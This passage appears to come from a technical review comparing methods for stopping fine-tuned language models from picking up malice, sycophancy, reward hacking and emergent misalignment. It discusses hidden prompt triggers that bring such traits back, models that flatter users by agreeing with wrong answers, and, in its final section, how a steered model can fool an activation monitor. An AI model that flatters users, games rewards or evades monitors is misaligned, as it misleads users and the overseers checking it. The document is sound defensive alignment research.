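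Anthropic describes preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting, but the two affect training differently. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on the heavy "evil" data using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | No defence | Inoculation prompts | Steering, coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token before training | 3.703 | 3.358 | 3.968 |
| Gradient cosine before training | 0.0122 | 0.0023 | −0.0214 |
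| Shift along the malice vector after training | +5.7 | +2.2 | −7.0 |
| Malice score after training | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts made the malicious answers easier to predict, raising the probability of a typical token from about 2.5% to 3.5%. Steering at this strength made the answers harder to predict, so "explaining away" describes prompting better than it describes steering.

Inoculation prompts also brought the push towards malice close to zero, but this doesn't seem to be why they protect the model. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the malice vector, the malice score under inoculation prompting barely changed (1.2 to 1.1), whereas steering lost part of its protection.

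### One prompt or several

The malice score of 31.6 comes from training in which Grant and colleagues picked one of three prompts at random for each example. Using the same prompt for every example protects far better. On the sycophantic data, the model scored 94.1 without a defence, 41.1 with randomly picked prompts, and an average of only 5.6 across nine prompts each used alone. A single prompt also nearly eliminated malice, but it stopped the model from learning to write in capitals, so they used three.

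At settings chosen to limit this side effect, neither inoculation prompting nor steering was better in every case. Llama-3.1-8B had a malice score of 0.9 after inoculation prompting and 55.8 after steering. Inoculation prompting also worked better against hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, but the two methods were about equal on malice in that model.

Some of the fixed prompt's advantage may come from conditional learning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, found that when a prompt is repeated throughout training, traits it doesn't describe can also come to depend on it, including ones the developer wants. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next weakened this dependence, so the model showed more of both the wanted and the unwanted trait without the prompt. A developer who sees a near-perfect result with one fixed prompt should therefore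 test the model with several other prompts before trusting that result.

Prompts do little for a model that already has the trait. In the heavy "evil" case, retraining with the three-prompt bank left the model only 0.7 points less malicious than retraining without a defence, while retraining with steering left it 61.0 points less malicious. On the moderate data, single prompts reduced the trait by 4.8 points on average, compared with 28.2 for steering.

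### Choosing a prompt

Wichers and colleagues propose choosing a prompt by trying several instructions on the original model and keeping the one that brings out the trait most strongly. Across four experiments, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the trait and how much protection it gave was between 0.57 and 0.90. Anthropic calls the correlation noisy and warns that a good prompt may be difficult to pick in advance. It also reports that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the protection.

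Small changes to the prompt's wording can matter a great deal. In a maths experiment where the model learned to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Complex traits may be even harder to write prompts for. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* points out that if such traits need a detailed prompt, the method is less useful to a developer who has only a general idea of what to prevent. Steering is also sensitive to wording, since the vector depends on how the contrast prompts are written.

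Prompts are also unreliable when the model can't or won't show the trait on request. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases:

- **A new skill.** They trained Llama-3.1-70B on French text written in a cipher, hoping that it would learn French but not the cipher. The cipher moves the first letter of each word forward by 7 places, the second by 8 and so on, so "bon" becomes "iww". The model could not use this cipher when asked.
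- **A refusal.** They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hate speech written in capitals. The model normally refuses to produce hate speech, even when a prompt tells it to.
- **A model that follows instructions poorly.** They trained the base version of Gemma-2-27B on sycophantic answers in capitals.

Inoculation prompting was among the weakest defences in these tests. Steering worked with the cipher and the hate speech but did not suppress the base model's sycophancy. Steering still did better than one might expect, because the researchers had to build the vectors from prompts that hardly brought out the traits.

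Prompts don't always have to meet this requirement either. None of the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried made the base Qwen2-7B cheat before training, so all of them would have failed the researchers' own selection test, yet they still reduced the cheating the model learned.

### Direct comparisons with steering

The study of attempts to bring traits back in steered models also compared how well steering and prompting suppressed those traits in ordinary tests.

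| Training data | Model | Unwanted trait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers that agree with the user | Gemma 2B | Sycophancy | Steering better, with a vector matched to the task |
| 6,000 false answers to trivia questions | Qwen3-32B | Emergent misalignment | Both removed it |
| About 1,000 examples of reward hacking | Mistral-Small-24B | Emergent misalignment | Both removed it |
| Maths answers in two or three languages | Mistral-Small-24B | Answering in one of the languages | Steering better |

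The ties are weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because even the models trained without a defense gave misaligned answers less than 3% of the time. The language result is stronger evidence, because the fellows compared steering with the best of six versions of inoculation prompting.

How well steering suppresses sycophancy depends on the contrast prompts used to build the vector. Steering suppressed it almost completely when the prompts were close to the maths task, but did worse than inoculation prompting when they came from outside the task. A developer who uses a ready-made sycophancy vector may therefore get less protection than the headline result suggests.

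This test also measured only whether the model agreed with a user's wrong answer. A model could stop agreeing without learning to give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes this problem in a rebuilt version of the same kind of maths task, where inoculation prompting rarely led models to correct the user. The fellows checked the steered model's maths separately, on questions where the user proposed no answer, so their results don't show whether steering avoids the problem.

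Subtracting a trait vector during training can make the model learn the trait more strongly, a kind of control that prompts handled poorly. In the three-language experiment, subtracting the Spanish vector sharply increased how often the finished model answered in Spanish. Training with the instruction "never speak Spanish" was intended to have the same effect but reduced its Spanish instead. Subtraction also increased sycophancy and the misalignment caused by reward hacking, but not the misalignment caused by the false trivia.

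A developer can also combine vectors. Adding the Spanish vector alone suppressed Spanish but left the model using more French than German. Adding the Spanish vector minus a tenth of the German vector also suppressed Spanish, but left French and German almost equal. It would be hard to request a tenth of a trait in a written instruction. However, languages are unusually easy to separate, and nobody has shown that vectors for traits such as malice and overconfidence combine as neatly.

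### Triggers that prompts leave behind

A model trained with an inoculation prompt can show the trait again when given a similar prompt, even a harmless one. Riché and colleagues found four kinds of system prompt that could bring the trait back: those that negated the original instruction, copied its sentence structure, used some of its keywords, or referred to the subject of the training data.

This is a serious weakness because a customer might write such a prompt by accident. For example, a company might make its assistant more malicious by telling it not to be malicious. Steering adds no such instruction to the training data, although researchers have only partly tested whether its effects are linked to the vector's absence.

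Developers may be able to reduce the misalignment these triggers cause with a further round of training. Gautam and Shah report in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* that consistency training did this. It teaches a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a prompt, so it directly targets the link between the trait and the trigger. They describe the extra training as requiring few resources.

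### Evidence from production

A practical advantage of inoculation prompting is that it changes only the training text, so customers can use it through a company's fine-tuning service, as Tan and colleagues did with OpenAI's. Only the company running the service could add preventative steering.

Inoculation prompting has also been tested in a much more realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned reward hacking in production reinforcement learning and then became misaligned more broadly. According to Riché and colleagues, the study found that an inoculation prompt reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%. The prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the models could still learn to hack.

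In reinforcement learning, a prompt that tells the model to cheat can make it explore more ways of cheating. Azarbal and colleagues address this with recontextualization, which generates answers under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, then trains the model on those answers under a prompt that encourages it. Steering differently when generating answers than when training on them might also avoid the failure that Kaczér and colleagues saw when they steered a small model throughout reinforcement learning.

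There seems to be no public report of a company using preventative steering to train a model it released, though companies disclose little about their training, so some may have done so. For developers of large models, the evidence for inoculation prompting is currently much better than the evidence for preventative steering.

### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the vector with a small LoRA adapter, which they train on data that shows only the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the original model and train a second adapter on the real data. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second. An adapter can change a model in more ways than a single vector can, and it can learn a trait that no prompt would bring out.

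They also built two versions with gates. A gate computes a number *g* between 0 and 1 for each part of the frozen adapter at each token, and multiplies that part by *g*. Training can then turn the trait down on tokens where it isn't needed. The "complementary" version also multiplies the trainable adapter by 1 − *g*. If *g* is 0.8, the frozen adapter acts at 80% of its strength and the trainable one at 20%, so the trainable adapter should learn less from the tokens that show the trait.

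The researchers compared these adapters with steering, inoculation prompting, CAFT and a drift penalty in nine experiments. Each dataset taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one experiment, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French and wanted the model to learn French without becoming misaligned. A defence that works only by preventing learning does poorly in these experiments because it also blocks the wanted trait.

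On average, steering and prompting were the best of the older methods. The plain adapter suppressed unwanted traits most strongly, but the model learned less of the wanted traits than with steering. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted traits as steering did and suppressed the unwanted ones better. The complementary version kept about as much of the wanted traits as ordinary fine-tuning did and suppressed the unwanted ones about as well as steering did.

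The results behind these averages differ greatly between experiments, and the confidence intervals are wide, so the adapters' advantage over steering could be small. In the four experiments on emergent misalignment, the researchers reported the best of three vectors but used the first adapter they trained, which favoured steering. But they tried only two coefficients at one layer, and a more careful search might have found a better balance for steering.

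Adapters also need a second training run and several thousand examples of the trait. Adapters trained on examples unrelated to the real training data worked about as well as those trained on matching examples. In three experiments where prompts left hidden triggers, the researchers found none with the plain adapter but several with the complementary version.

### Removing a direction with CAFT

Steering adds the unwanted direction during training, whereas CAFT takes it away. The developer finds a set of directions linked to the trait and sets the activations' components along them to zero at several layers. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1, the model carries on with

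*h′* = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

This also blocks the gradient along those directions, so training can't use them to fit the data. After training, the developer stops removing them.

Adding and removing the same direction could both prevent a trait, perhaps because removing it sometimes adds to it. CAFT removes a direction by setting the model's component along it to zero. Zero has no special meaning in the residual stream, so this can raise or lower the component. Suppose the component along the malice vector is normally −3. Setting it to zero raises it by 3, just as steering with a coefficient of 0.6 and a malice vector of length 5 would. If the component is normally 2, setting it to zero lowers it by 2.

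The developers of preventative steering suggested that this explains CAFT's success against malice and sycophancy, because the original model's components along those vectors were negative. In an online discussion, CAFT's developers tested the idea on a Qwen model and a Mistral model by separating CAFT's two effects, changing the activations and blocking the gradient. Changing only the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT in one model but gave no protection in the other. In that second model, blocking only the gradient restored most of the protection.

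CAFT may therefore act as a form of steering in some models and work by blocking the gradient in others. Researchers could help settle this by setting the components to zero in the original model, without training it, and seeing whether its answers become more or less malicious. If the steering explanation is right, the answers should become more malicious in the model where changing the activations was enough.

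The gradient result also differs from Grant and colleagues' finding that removing the push along the malice vector barely protected the model. CAFT removes several directions, which its developers found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, while Grant and colleagues removed only one. Their model may have learned malice along other directions.

CAFT did worse than steering on average in the nine experiments by Riché and colleagues. They used a modified version of CAFT that took its directions from the inoculation adapter, so the original procedure might have done better or worse.

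### Penalties for drifting from the original model

A more general approach is to discourage fine-tuning from changing the model too much. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the fine-tuned model gives each possible next token a probability *p*ᵢ and the original gives it *q*ᵢ, the divergence is

*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

*D* is zero when the two models agree. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, *D* is about 0.51. The developer multiplies *D* by a coefficient and adds the result to the loss. This method requires no description of the trait, which is useful when the developer doesn't know what the data might teach.

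The penalty also discourages changes the developer wants. Steering did not interfere with learning Kaczér and colleagues' altered algebra task, but a model trained with the penalty solved at most 1% of the altered problems, no more than before training. The penalty did no harm on the Faroese questions, perhaps because they required a smaller change in the model's usual behaviour.

Riché and colleagues computed the penalty on unrelated, neutral text instead of the training data. This lets the model change on the task itself but penalizes changes that carry over to other subjects. The method did worst overall in their comparison because they wanted one of the two traits to carry over.

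Kaczér and colleagues also tried LDIFS, which penalises changes in the activations at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect on emergent misalignment.

### Blocking particular features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalise changes only in features that control misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became misaligned, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity had changed most. They kept 20 features that caused misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when reversed in the misaligned one.

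They then fine-tuned the original model again with a one-sided penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

where *z* is the feature's activity in the model during training and *z*₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text. If *z*₀ is 2, raising the feature to 5 costs 9 and lowering it to 1 costs nothing. The penalty leaves all other features free to change, unlike a KL penalty.

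Over six kinds of training data, this method reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave only about 4% fewer bad answers on the narrow task. The features came from financial advice alone, so a developer might not have to search for new ones for every dataset. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better balance between safety and learning the narrow task than they got from preventative steering, inoculation prompting or a KL penalty.

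However, misalignment gradually returned when they trained for longer, even with a strong penalty. They traced the cause to the layers up to the penalised layer. Restoring the original model's activations at that layer removed the misalignment, so training had apparently found other directions there that produced the same behaviour. Misalignment stayed lower when they also penalised newly discovered features.

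Steering may be less prone to this gradual return, since malice in Grant and colleagues' steered model levelled off early in training. But the two studies used different data and models, and no one has compared the methods over long training runs.

### Mixing in safe data

The simplest alternative is to add good examples to the bad ones. A model that became a malicious assistant would then predict the good examples less well, which pushes gradient descent toward a narrower change.

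Kaczér and colleagues improved on random selection by choosing examples that a misaligned model finds unusually hard to predict. For each candidate, they computed the loss *L*ₘ averaged over several misaligned models and the loss *L*ₐ of an aligned one. The score was

*s* = (*L*ₘ − *L*ₐ)/(*L*ₐ + ε)

where ε is a small constant, unrelated to the steering coefficient, that stops very low losses from dominating. Ignoring ε, an example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 1.1 and 1.0 scores 0.1. They removed refusals, which scored highly but made the model less coherent, and added enough of the best examples to equal 5% of the training data.

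The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B over insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The last column compares narrow bad behaviour with that of the undefended model.

| Defence | Reduction in broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Narrow bad behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Preventative steering | 97% | 4% | 53% |
| Selected safe data | 94% | 13% | 102% |
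| KL penalty | 92% | 1% | 49% |
| Random safe data | 87% | 18% | 99% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 14% | 93% |
| LDIFS | 2% | 18% | 101% |

Kaczér and colleagues ranked mixing in selected safe data best overall because it prevented nearly as much broad misalignment as steering while still letting the model learn the narrow task. In their small reinforcement learning test, steering stopped the model from improving at maths, but mixing in randomly chosen safe data did not.

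That ranking depends on what the developer wants. Riché and colleagues argue that few people want a model to learn bad medical advice while staying harmless elsewhere. On these figures, a developer who wants to prevent both the bad advice and harm elsewhere would prefer steering, since it also prevented much of the narrow behaviour and left more answers coherent. Safe data is the better choice for a company that sells fine-tuning and wants to honour unusual requests.

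Inoculation prompting did much worse here than in Grant and colleagues' experiments. Kaczér and colleagues used one general instruction to be evil and malicious, which may be a poor description of subtly bad advice. They report that the method worked well in the 32-billion-parameter model, so model size may matter too. The figures for the 7B model come from single training runs, but a gap as large as 42% versus 97% is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

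Dubiński and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Riché and colleagues, found that mixing good examples with misaligned ones can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Kaczér and colleagues did not check their models for this.

### Does steering spoil an independent check?

One objection to steering is that it interferes with the model's internals. Researchers hope to detect hidden misalignment by reading activations, and this check is most trustworthy when training has not directly manipulated those activations. A commenter on the fellows' comparison argued that inoculation prompting leaves interpretability as a more independent test because it changes only the training text.

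The objection has some force, because Grant and colleagues' steered model became more malicious while its activations moved away from malice. A monitor that measured only activity along the malice vector would have rated it safer than the original model. Inoculation prompts left the activations slightly closer to malice, so the same monitor would at least have shown the direction of the change correctly.

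This is less of a problem than training a model to satisfy the monitor. Steering adds a fixed vector and never directly rewards low malice readings, although training pushes them down as the model compensates for the vector. BLOCK-EM penalises the readings directly, and misalignment returned through features that the penalty did not cover.

A developer can limit the damage by not using the steering vector for detection as well. After steering to prevent malice, they could look for it with sparse autoencoder features or a classifier trained on different examples. They could also confirm that this detector recognises malice in steered models known to have kept some. Behavioural tests are still necessary, because a detector with a similar direction to the steering vector could fail in the same way.
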